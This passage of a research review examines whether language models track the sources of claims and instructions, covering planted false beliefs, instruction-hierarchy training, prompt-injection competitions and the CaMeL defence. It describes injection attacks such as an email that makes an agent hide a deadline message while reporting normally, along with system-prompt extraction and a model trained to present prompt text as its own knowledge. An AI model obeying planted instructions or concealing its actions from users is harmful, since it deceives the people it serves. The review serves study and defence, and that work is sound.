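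The misperception doesn't require hostile text either. The conversation about tomatoes was harmless, as presumably were most of the 200 others, yet the probes still assigned their text to the wrong role when the tags were wrong. Like real attacks, these tests involved a conflict between the tag and other cues. The experiment with documents about capitals had no such conflict, because the documents weren't disguised as anything else.

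The kind of source probably matters too. Reading an answer and recalling it require different computations, so a model's internal states will differ between the two even if training never rewards it for tracking the source. But to distinguish a user's command from the same words on a web page, a model has to carry information from the tag to every word that follows, and ordinary training does little to reward this. This explanation is an inference, but it fits both sets of results.

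A study of image-processing models shows that a model can read an internal signal and still attribute it to the wrong source. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added the internal pattern for a concept, such as an airplane, while a model was answering questions about a picture. They told the model beforehand that they might insert a "thought" this way, and asked what it saw, whether a thought had been inserted, and what the thought was. When the picture was plain grey, Gemma 3 27B correctly named the thought without claiming to see it in 35 percent of trials, and it almost never reported a thought when none had been inserted. The other five models showed no comparable ability.

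Gemma misjudged the pattern's source more often when the pattern was stronger. Doubling the strength raised reports of seeing the object from 23 to 51 percent of trials. People make the same mistake with vivid mental images. A real object in the picture also interfered, reducing correct reports of the thought from 35 to 3 percent. With different instructions, Gemma reported inserted thoughts for 93 percent of ordinary pictures, usually naming something it associated with the object, such as "loyalty" for a dog. Gemma was evidently inferring the source from cues, and the wording of the instructions affected how it interpreted them.

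Some internal signals seem to support the explanation that models record the source of text but don't use it. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models the same command in two kinds of user message, one asking the model to carry it out and the other asking for a summary. A probe could tell the two apart with an AUC of about 0.92 in Qwen and Llama, even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and message type after training. The role tag was the same in both messages, so the probe measured whether the model had understood the user's request, not who had sent the text.

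Yu and colleagues then swapped the hidden state's component along this instruction-or-data direction between a weather request and a calculation request. In Qwen's layers 18 to 22, the swap changed which tool the model chose in 82 to 98 percent of cases. In layers 8 to 16, it never did, although the distinction between instructions and data was already readable there. They interpret this as a gap between what can be read from the hidden state and what affects the model's actions. But both requests were real instructions, so a component that encoded only whether something was an instruction should have been much the same in each. The component apparently also carried information about which tool to use.

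*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a similar delay in Qwen3-4B. Probes could detect an attack in the early layers, but changing the hidden states before layer 19 had a negligible effect on compliance. Any system that works in stages may detect something before acting on it, so the delay alone doesn't show that the model records a source and then ignores it. To show that, researchers would need to find that the record is still correct when the model complies.

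Gupta and Tembey cite a result from 634 cases in which a probe indicated that Qwen3-8B had registered a planted instruction. In 47 percent of these cases, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. However, a model can recognise that an instruction is risky and still believe that the user sent it.

Models fooled by planted instructions that imitate the user also named the wrong source when asked, which supports the explanation that models infer the source from cues. For ordinary documents, the cache experiments are evidence against the explanation that models have no record of the source at all. That record could still be wrong. If a model mistook a web page's words for the user's while reading them, its stored states would presumably reflect the mistake, and a later source report based on them would repeat it. Afendulev and colleagues could test this by giving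 their models a document that imitates the user's style, then checking whether the stored record matches the document's tag or the imitated user.

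## Changing the training or the architecture

A model may internally record where a text came from without this affecting its behavior. To test this, researchers can give models better information about sources and see whether they accept fewer planted claims and instructions. If they do, and the comparison models were otherwise trained the same way, then the lack of that information was part of the problem. Researchers can also plant a false belief through training, in which case the conversation contains no document that the belief can be traced to.

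### Beliefs planted by training

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers plant a belief by having one language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false statement as true, then training a second model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deep such beliefs go. (The 2005 psychology paper with the same title is unrelated.) They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. For comparison, they put the same claims in the system message of an unaltered model, using the most convincing of 20 versions.

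They counted a belief as deep if the model used it in related tasks, kept it when challenged, and represented it internally like a true statement. For the cake belief, one related task was to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. The challenges included telling the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, and having it debate another model for four turns.

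Prompting and training both got models to use the false facts in related tasks. When challenged, the prompted models often gave up the false facts, while the trained models mostly kept them and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Having Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, hardly increased how often it gave up planted beliefs.

A likely reason is that a claim in a prompt leaves the model's parametric knowledge unchanged. The claim makes the false answer more probable, and a challenger can cancel that effect by pressing for the other answer. Training changes how strongly the model prefers one answer over the other, so a challenger has to overcome the model's own preference.

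Training can also make a model act on false claims in a prompt without mentioning where they came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in a labelled part of the system message. When the original Qwen3-8B went along with one, it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt. They then trained the model on synthetic documents about other facts, placing each document's fact before it in the same labelled part. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the original model acted on the false fact without mentioning the prompt in 9 percent of replies. This rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The trained model sometimes invented authorities for a claim and dismissed the truth as outdated.

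Training had therefore taught the model to present text from its prompt as its own knowledge. When challenged, the trained model also held on to the false facts better than the original model, though not as well as models trained on documents about the specific fact. This fits the idea that a claim is easier to give up when its source is known, but the training may have changed more than how the model attributes claims. A further training stage rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger point out that this could teach a model to omit the source without strengthening its belief in the fact.

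Planted beliefs were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge. One of the models trained by Slocum and colleagues used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that planted beliefs may depend on context, as in the gravity example, or may still be a role the model is playing. On the question of role-play, Slocum and colleagues found that a model told to pretend a false fact was true did well on direct questions but, unlike the trained models, did poorly when told to scrutinise its answers.

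The internal evidence is also mixed. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the planted facts as true. The researchers then trained stricter probes on a smaller model that held 20 planted falsehoods and 20 planted truths. These probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which concerned events around or after the model's original training cutoff. Plausible false claims about recent events may therefore be the hardest to detect once a model has been trained on them.

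### From a false fact to a wrong decision

A belief can also affect decisions in ways that asking about it directly doesn't reveal. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered fact. They trained control models the same way on the true capitals. They then used the models' answers in a game. A simple program has eight city cards and must find a country's capital by asking the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities. The program then picks the card that best fits the answers.

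When asked directly, the misled models preferred the false capital 96 to 100 percent of the time. In the game, their answers led the program to the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than the control models' answers did. The game's design explains part of this gap, because the program can correct any single wrong answer, but the effect was already weaker on individual yes-or-no questions. The false training also caused other errors. With Gemma 2 9B, the program found the right capital 62 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the control.

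After less training on false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases on the direct test. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one. The training had nearly erased the model's preference for the true capital in these cases, so a test that recorded only the preferred answer would have missed the change.

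Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair one model by training it on the true capitals. It again preferred the right answer at least 96 percent of the time, but the program now found the right card in only 11 percent of games, slightly worse than chance. Control models that received the same correction scored 88 percent. The repaired model's yes-or-no answers had become almost random. They did not reflect a surviving false belief, because the program rarely chose the false capital. Accuracy in the game fell much less when the false statements had originally appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them.

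A second experiment used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which falsely said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers to general questions about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, so a search for that figure would have missed the other eight. Those eight kept the story but changed the number, much as people remember the gist of an event and forget the details.

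### Why a trained fact has no retrievable origin

If a web page in a conversation turns out to be false, an assistant can in principle go back and discount whatever it took from that page. It can't normally do this for a page it read in training. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to increase the total

log P(x₁; θ) + log P(x₂; θ) + … + log P(xₘ; θ)

where x₁ to xₘ are the texts of the training documents. The total depends only on how well the model predicts the words, so the model gains nothing by also recording which document they came from. All the documents adjust the same parameters too. Thousands of pages saying that cakes bake at 450°F produce a stronger preference for that answer, not thousands of separate memories. A model can learn to associate a claim with an author or web address that appears in the text, but it often doesn't need to.

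Slocum and colleagues asked models which false information they had recently learned in training. After training on synthetic documents alone, some models could name the planted topic. But they named it about as often when asked which true information they had learned, so the topic had probably just become unusually prominent. The witnesses who said an object had been in a picture because it felt familiar made a similar mistake. When the researchers mixed in ordinary web pages and put a special prefix on each synthetic document, the models almost completely lost the ability to name the topic, while the planted beliefs stayed about as deep.

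### Putting identifiers in the training documents

An early attempt to supply the missing record added an identifier to each document's text, so the model had to learn to predict it. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100,000 short documents about invented people. They then taught it to answer questions and cite the right identifier, using examples from half the documents, and tested it on the other half.

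Where the identifier appeared made a large difference. Putting it once at the beginning or end of each document worked only for the documents used in the citation examples, probably because the model had linked the identifier to the document as a whole rather than to each fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. The model's first choice of identifier was then right for 47 percent of the questions it answered correctly about the other documents. Putting the identifier at the end also worked if the model first recited the rest of the document, but that made every answer longer.

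Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80 percent longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. Training also required several copies of each document, each with its sentences in a different order. Each fact appeared in only one document, whereas a claim on the web may appear on thousands of pages, so it is unclear how well the method would work there.

The experiment shows that models can retain the origin of what they learn. None of the documents were misleading, so it doesn't show whether this would protect models from misleading claims. A model could learn to cite an unreliable page correctly and still accept its claims, just as Gemini 2.5 Pro used a grant programme from fan fiction that it had flagged as needing caution.

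### Learning which sources to trust

A model might not need to name a source if it gave less weight to unreliable documents during training. Work by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues in 2024 suggested that models can learn to do this as they train, giving more weight to documents that look reliable.

Slocum and colleagues looked for this effect by rewriting their synthetic documents. They attributed the false claims to well-known people and institutions in one version, to fictional ones in another, and to nobody in a third. The models believed the claims to about the same degree in all three. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

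This contrasts with claims in a prompt, where a professor influenced even base models more than an unreliable stranger did. One possible reason is that every document in a set made the same false claim. The training never included a case where a reputable author was right and an unknown one was wrong, so nothing in it taught the model to weigh authors differently. If so, teaching a model which sources to trust would require training it on such disagreements.

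### Training the order of authority

For planted instructions, developers can train models directly on who has authority. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2024. OpenAI's current version is the training set described by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, which defines the ranking of roles mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting from the highest. Then

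Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

If the developer requires replies in a certain format and the user asks for French, the model should write French in that format. If the user then asks for a PIN that the developer has told the model to keep secret, the two instructions conflict, and the model should ignore the user's request. Taken literally, the rule would also let a web page add any request that didn't conflict with the other instructions, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec gives commands in tool results no authority.

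The training uses simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, that a short program can grade. A second model writes a message meant to make the trained model break the rule, tests it, and revises it if it fails. As the trained model improves, the attacks have to improve too. Some tasks include requests that look forbidden but are allowed, such as a request for a password that the developer has said is not confidential. The trained model loses points if it refuses them.

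Guo and colleagues applied this to GPT-5-Mini. The share of replies that followed the ranking rose from 84 to 94 percent across 16 tests, and from 64 to 88 percent when human testers adapted their attacks to the model. The gains largely carried over to unfamiliar tasks. For example, the model correctly handled 95 percent of conflicts between developer and user, up from 83, though it stayed at 86 percent for conflicts between system and developer. It kept its scores in science and mathematics but became slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its replies beat those of OpenAI's older model o1 in 66 percent of comparisons, down from 71.

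These results show that training can make models much harder to hijack, but not how it does so. The models may have become better at identifying who is speaking, or more likely to act on distinctions they could already make. Another possibility is that they became better at recognising attacks without relying more on roles.

### Shortcuts

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found evidence that an earlier form of this training had mostly taught a model to recognise attacks. They trained GPT-3.5 on examples based on the 2024 method and gave it rules about when to refuse a request. They then added an instruction to ignore those rules, either to the user's message or to the system message. A model that respects roles should keep refusing when the instruction comes from the user but comply much more often when it comes from the system message. Before the training,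 the model refused 100 percent of the time when the instruction came from the user and 74 percent when it came from the system message. Afterwards it refused more than 99 percent of the time in both cases, so the training had made it less sensitive to roles.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B only on harmless examples so that it wouldn't memorise attacks. The system message set a task, such as classifying a text, and the user's message could be read either as material for that task or as a separate request. The model learned to treat it as material and resisted many attacks it had never seen. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, its replies hardly changed. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions, regardless of which role they came from.

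Adding swapped examples to the training data fixed much of this. Resistance to one set of attempts to extract the system message rose from 33 to 96 percent. The swapped examples worked because the role was the only cue to how the model should treat the text.

The model had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to obey whatever came closest to the start of the text. When the system message began with a general remark such as "You are an AI assistant" before the actual task, the model became much easier to hijack. The same remark after the task did less harm. Putting blank tokens before the task also made the model easier to hijack, as did changing only the position numbers that mark each token's place. Training that varies where the task appears can reduce this problem too, but the researchers expected such fixes to keep revealing new shortcuts indefinitely.

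They therefore tried to make the boundary between roles easier to detect by leaving a gap in the position numbers. If the system message ends at position 8 and the gap is 512, the user's message starts at position 521. Without the swapped examples, the gap raised resistance to the extraction attacks from 33 to 62 percent in Llama and from 70 to 92 percent in Gemma 2. Resistance to task hijacking rose much less, from 33 to 37 percent in Llama and from 37 to 50 percent in Gemma 2. The gap had little effect on ordinary requests. But the experiments covered only two roles in a fixed order, and an agent's conversation may switch between users and tools hundreds of times.

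OpenAI's newer training set includes harmless requests that look forbidden, so a model can't succeed by refusing everything that mentions a password. The trained model also became better at resisting forged system messages, which were not part of its training. But all the attacks in the training set come from lower-ranking roles, so a model could still do well by recognising what attacks look like. Wang and colleagues' swap test would show whether the trained model does this.

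### Marking every token

Special tokens mark only the boundaries of a message, so the model has to work out the role of each token in between. Several newer designs mark every token instead. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is normally the same whether the token came from the user or a web page. One design from 2024, called segment embeddings, adds a second list of learned numbers to each token's embedding, with a different list for each role.

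*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of text that the model should read but not obey. It turns each pair of numbers (a, b) in an embedding into (−b, a), which requires no extra parameters. The surrounding software decides which tokens to rotate, so an attacker can't imitate the rotation by writing in a certain style. The design is therefore a useful test of the explanation, supported by Ye and colleagues' role probes, that models infer sources from cues that can be imitated.

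The researchers compared this design with segment embeddings and with ordinary boundary tokens in six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. All had the same training on ordinary instructions, with no attacks. The table gives the average percentage of planted instructions that succeeded.

| Test | Boundary tokens only | Segment embeddings | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in text | 15 | 12 | 5 |
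| Instructions planted in code tasks | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Material similar to the training data | 46 | 46 | 28 |
| Unfamiliar material | 45 | 51 | 36 |

The rotation helped in every row, but the gain on unfamiliar material came almost entirely from two models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. In the other four models, the attack success rate changed by 5 points or less, and in one it rose. The design also helped less when users tried to override the system message. It lowered the success rate of those attempts by about 9 points on two tests and by 3 points or less on two others.

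In a more direct test of the mark, Zverev and colleagues took a model trained with the rotation and removed the rotation from only the planted instruction, changing nothing else. The model then followed the instruction almost twice as often. This is unusually clear evidence that information about a token's role affects whether a model obeys an instruction, and it supports the view that ordinary models are vulnerable partly because their information about roles is too weak.

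Segment embeddings may have done poorly because their signal fades. A probe could identify a token's role perfectly in the first layers of a model with segment embeddings, but in later layers it did no better than in an ordinary model. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, avoid this by adding the signal again at every layer:

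h′ = h + s

Here *h* is the token's hidden state as it enters a layer, and *s* is a list of numbers learned for that layer and role. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three roles, this adds about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005 percent.

They compared renewing the signal at every layer with using boundary tokens or ordinary segment embeddings, in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Every version received the same training, which included examples of attacks. The attackers could use the model's internal calculations to search for the most effective string of tokens. Renewing the signal at every layer reduced the success rate of these attacks by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 compared with the earlier designs, and the quality of ordinary replies fell only slightly. On one of the two sets of test questions, every attack tried to make the model print the word "hacked!", so those results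 are weak evidence of resistance to subtler instructions.

Both designs depend on software to separate instructions from material. That works for an email program, where messages from strangers are always material. It works less well when a user pastes in an article with a hidden request at the bottom, because all of it arrives as the user's text. A role mark would not have stopped chatbots from accepting Germain's hot-dog ranking either, since his page contained no instructions.

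## Deployed systems: hijacked agents and false documents

Germain's ranking could mislead people only about hot dogs. Two years earlier, a medical researcher in Sweden began a similar test with an invented illness.

### An invented eye condition

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team made up bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, with symptoms of sore eyes and pink eyelids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students how a language model could present a loosely mentioned condition as an established disease.

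The preprints were full of signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and his university doesn't exist. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes its participants as "fifty made-up individuals". It gives some of them skin types Q and Z, although the standard scale runs from I to VI. The light it calls "blue" has wavelengths in the green to red range. The stated funding came from "the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery".

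In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini blamed it on blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the condition, and others were to people who only described symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström described how the chatbots reached the diagnosis from symptoms. They first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses. By then she had supplied most of the details in the fake papers, much as an interviewer does by asking leading questions.

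People were fooled too. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes at a hospital in India. They called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the second preprint. They may not have read the preprint. The claim also fit their data, in which patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time and those with mild darkening averaged 3.1. Children and adults also accept a false suggestion more easily when it fits what they already expect.

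The citation left out the preprint's warning signs. The preprint's funding statement mentioned Sideshow Bob, but readers of the dermatologists' paper saw only one sober sentence in a peer-reviewed journal. Memory software does something similar when it records a casual remark as a flat statement. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, though she offers no test of this.

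The journal retracted the dermatologists' paper in March 2026. The preprint server withdrew the second fake paper, credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), on April 10, 2026, almost two years after posting it. ChatGPT still gave the journal Nature inconsistent answers that year, describing bixonimania as probably a made-up label and then, a few days later, as real, according to Futurism.

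### What one case can't show

Osmanovic Thunström's test had no control group. Chatbots sometimes invent a meaning for a term they have never seen, so they might have described bixonimania as real even if nobody had written about it. To test this, a researcher could invent a second disease with an equally plausible name, publish nothing about it, and ask the same questions about both. Neither magazine reports how many questions it took to get the quoted answers, so the chatbots may have accepted the disease nearly every time or only rarely.

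It is also unclear how the claim reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström mainly describes a route through training data collected from the web. But the chatbots were repeating the claim within weeks of the first blog post, which is very fast for a company to collect the text, train a model on it and release it. They more likely found the pages by searching the web. The second preprint can't have influenced the answers from April 2024, because the server posted it on May 6. The route matters because a claim learned in training is much harder to trace and discount than one found in a search.

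The case also doesn't show that chatbots are more gullible than doctors. Nobody gave a group of doctors the same papers and questions, and we don't know how many researchers saw the preprints and dismissed them. Nobody published a second version of the papers without the jokes, so we can't tell whether those warning signs made the chatbots more cautious.

### How often planted instructions succeed

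Successful attacks are easier to count when the attacker plants instructions, because the agent either takes the unwanted action or doesn't. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with several AI developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The 41 scenarios involved assistants with tools, coding agents, and agents that operate a computer through its screen.

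Attackers controlled part of one email, file or web page. They could see the conversation up to that point, knew which action they had to trigger, and could keep trying. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and an automated judge confirmed that the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it.

By this standard, success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models took the harmful action more often than this. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16 percent of attempts, but its reply passed the second check in only about half of these. Attackers found at least one successful attack against Gemini in each of the 37 main scenarios, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

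A success rate of 0.5 percent sounds low, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts aren't independent, and attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.5 in most of the competition's scenarios. But for every model, successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

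Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, has newer figures. In one test, Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from its competitions that had worked against many models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 percent with 15. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4 and 4.8 percent. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, with a rate of 9.2 percent at 15 attempts, and most of the rest had rates between 24 and 53 percent. Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, which may or may not include extra safeguards, so the models may not have had equivalent protection.

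Anthropic also reports tests in which the attackers had practised. In the tests of coding and of operating a screen, the attacker was Shade, an automated system from Gray Swan that had trained on the test scenarios. Shade got 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 screen scenarios. Gray Swan later built a stronger version for coding, with longer training and more varied attacks. For the browser test, professional testers developed attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then allowed 10 attempts at each of 110 scenarios. An attempt succeeded if the model followed the planted instruction.

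The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting. The first three columns of figures are for models without safeguards specific to planted instructions.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5.1 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 9.26 | 2.68 | 0.30 | 2.05 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87 | 90.93 | 19.47 | 12.80 |
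| Operating a screen | 0.07 | 0.18 | 2.25 | 0.07 |
| Browser | 2.64 | 2.09 | 0.28 | 0 |

Many of the results in the Fable 5.1 column come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When a separate classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, Anthropic's software passes it to Opus 4.8, which gave 95 percent of the answers in the first coding test and about 64 percent in the second. All the successful coding attacks were against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 cases in the second test, and no attack succeeded in any of them. This is encouraging, but the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous cases.

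The main safeguard inspects the results of tool calls before the model acts on them and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. The browser test added a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and none of the 1,100 attempts got past both. With the main safeguard on, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios.

Other models show the same differences between settings as Fable 5.1. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's earlier figures for Opus 4.8 varied by a factor of ten depending on where the agent was working. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when an attack came directly through the chat and higher ones when it came through tools or outside content. A single attack success rate for a model therefore means little without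 the setting, the attacker and the number of attempts.

### Do more capable models resist better?

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, with a correlation of −0.31, but a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance with only 13 models. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so greater capability could protect strongly against hijacking or make it slightly more likely.

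Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 percent on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. Within the Claude family, resistance rose with capability, with attacks succeeding 1.3 percent of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0 percent against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 percent against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. This fits the gains OpenAI got by training a model to rank instructions by who gave them.

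In Anthropic's newer results, resistance to hijacking doesn't follow the order of capability even within one model family. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes it as less capable than Anthropic's Opus and Mythos classes, and Fable 5.1 was the company's most capable model in September. Yet of the three models in the table, Sonnet 5 was the hardest to hijack in coding and in the browser and the easiest to hijack when operating a screen. These results don't show that capability makes models easier to hijack, because the attackers had practised on other Claude models and their attacks may have suited some of the newer ones better than others. Many of the answers also came from Opus 4.8.

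Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help either. When Opus 5 operated a screen, reasoning beforehand lowered the attack success rate from 3.57 to 0.18 percent, but against the stronger coding attacker the rate rose from 85 to 91 percent. For Sonnet 5, reasoning roughly halved the rate in both tests.

Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's ordinary work, which may be why capability helped so little in the competition. For example, one harmful action was for an agent sorting email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. A model that checks whether this is a sensible thing for an email assistant to do will find nothing odd, because the only problem is that a stranger asked for it. Even a capable model would have no reason to refuse if it mistook the stranger's text for the user's, as in the experiments on role confusion.

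Capability doesn't reliably protect a model from false claims of authority either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. It was also more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when the request came in a system message and the harm seemed low, though this is compliance rather than a source error.

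### Why fixed tests overstate safety

On Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 less than 5 percent of the time. The stronger version of Shade succeeded against it in 91 percent of single attempts. The two tests used different scenarios, so the attackers' skill doesn't explain the whole gap. But a fixed set contains only attacks that somebody has already found, usually against other models, and adding more scenarios wouldn't fix that weakness.

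Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus 4.5. A test made up mostly of attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost immune, even if someone who studied that model could attack it successfully. A model trained on known attacks may also have learned to recognise only those attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

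Even thousands of failed attempts by real people leave this problem unsolved. In June 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge to hijack an assistant, in which all 6,000 attempts had failed. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below

3 / n

with 95 percent confidence. For 6,000 attempts that is 0.05 percent. But the limit applies only to more attempts of the same kind, and Willison points out that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. He advises against deploying a system in which a planted instruction could cause irreversible damage.

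Tests with practised attackers can instead overstate the risk. Shade had trained on the scenarios it faced and got 200 attempts at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and that each failed attempt makes them more likely to be caught. But Shade developed its coding attacks by practising against earlier Claude models, so an attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

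None of these tests measures how often agents are hijacked in ordinary use, which also depends on how many people try to hijack them. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. If the attack works 0.1 percent of the time, it would hijack about one of the thousand assistants that read the email.

### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Some designers assume that a model will sometimes be fooled and use ordinary software to limit the damage. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that keep untrusted text from controlling what an agent does next. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is an information-flow design, in which software labels each piece of data with its origin, keeps the label attached as the data moves through the system, and checks it before any action.

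For example, in one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email is about a contract deadline, and another is a fake marketing message with a planted instruction to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. Dziemian and colleagues describe a successful attack in which an ordinary agent did both and gave the user a normal-looking summary.

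Suppose the user also wants the contract sent to a lawyer whose address is in the deadline email. A system like CaMeL could handle the request in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has each one summarised and checked for urgency, finds the lawyer's address, and sends the contract there.
2. A second model reads the emails one at a time. It can return a summary or an address, but it can't use tools or change the program.
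3. The software that runs the program labels everything the second model returns with the email it came from.
4. Before sending the contract, the software checks the address's label against a rule, such as that contracts may go only to addresses the user has typed or saved.

The marketing message can't get the deadline email marked as read, because the program has no step that does this and the model that reads the message has no tools. It also can't remove that email from the summary, because the second model reads each email separately. If the model read them all at once, the planted text could still affect what it wrote about the other emails.

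The lawyer's address is a harder case. Its label shows that it came from an email, so the software stops and asks the user to confirm it. This protects the user if someone has forged the deadline email and inserted their own address. It also interrupts her when the email is genuine, and if this happens often she may start approving requests without reading them. A looser rule that trusted addresses in colleagues' emails would interrupt her less but fail if someone broke into a colleague's account.

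Some tasks don't fit the design. If the user says "Do whatever Dana's email asks", the planning model can't write the program, because it isn't allowed to read the email. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents with tools. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the defence.

The design moves source monitoring out of the model and into the software around it. The model that reads the emails may be no better at telling who is speaking, so a low rate of hijacking in such a system is not evidence that the model tracks its sources. The design is also much better at preventing unwanted actions than at keeping false claims out of the model's answers. If the user asked for a summary of recent research on sore eyes, the software could correctly label the bixonimania preprint as coming from a public website,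 but the summary could still present the disease as real.

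## How to test whether a model tracks its sources

In a system like CaMeL, the software can block unwanted actions even if the model can't tell who wrote what. To find out whether the model itself tracks its sources, researchers have to plant claims in known places and trace how each one affects the model's answers. The design proposed below combines parts of existing experiments on people and models.

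### The steps in order

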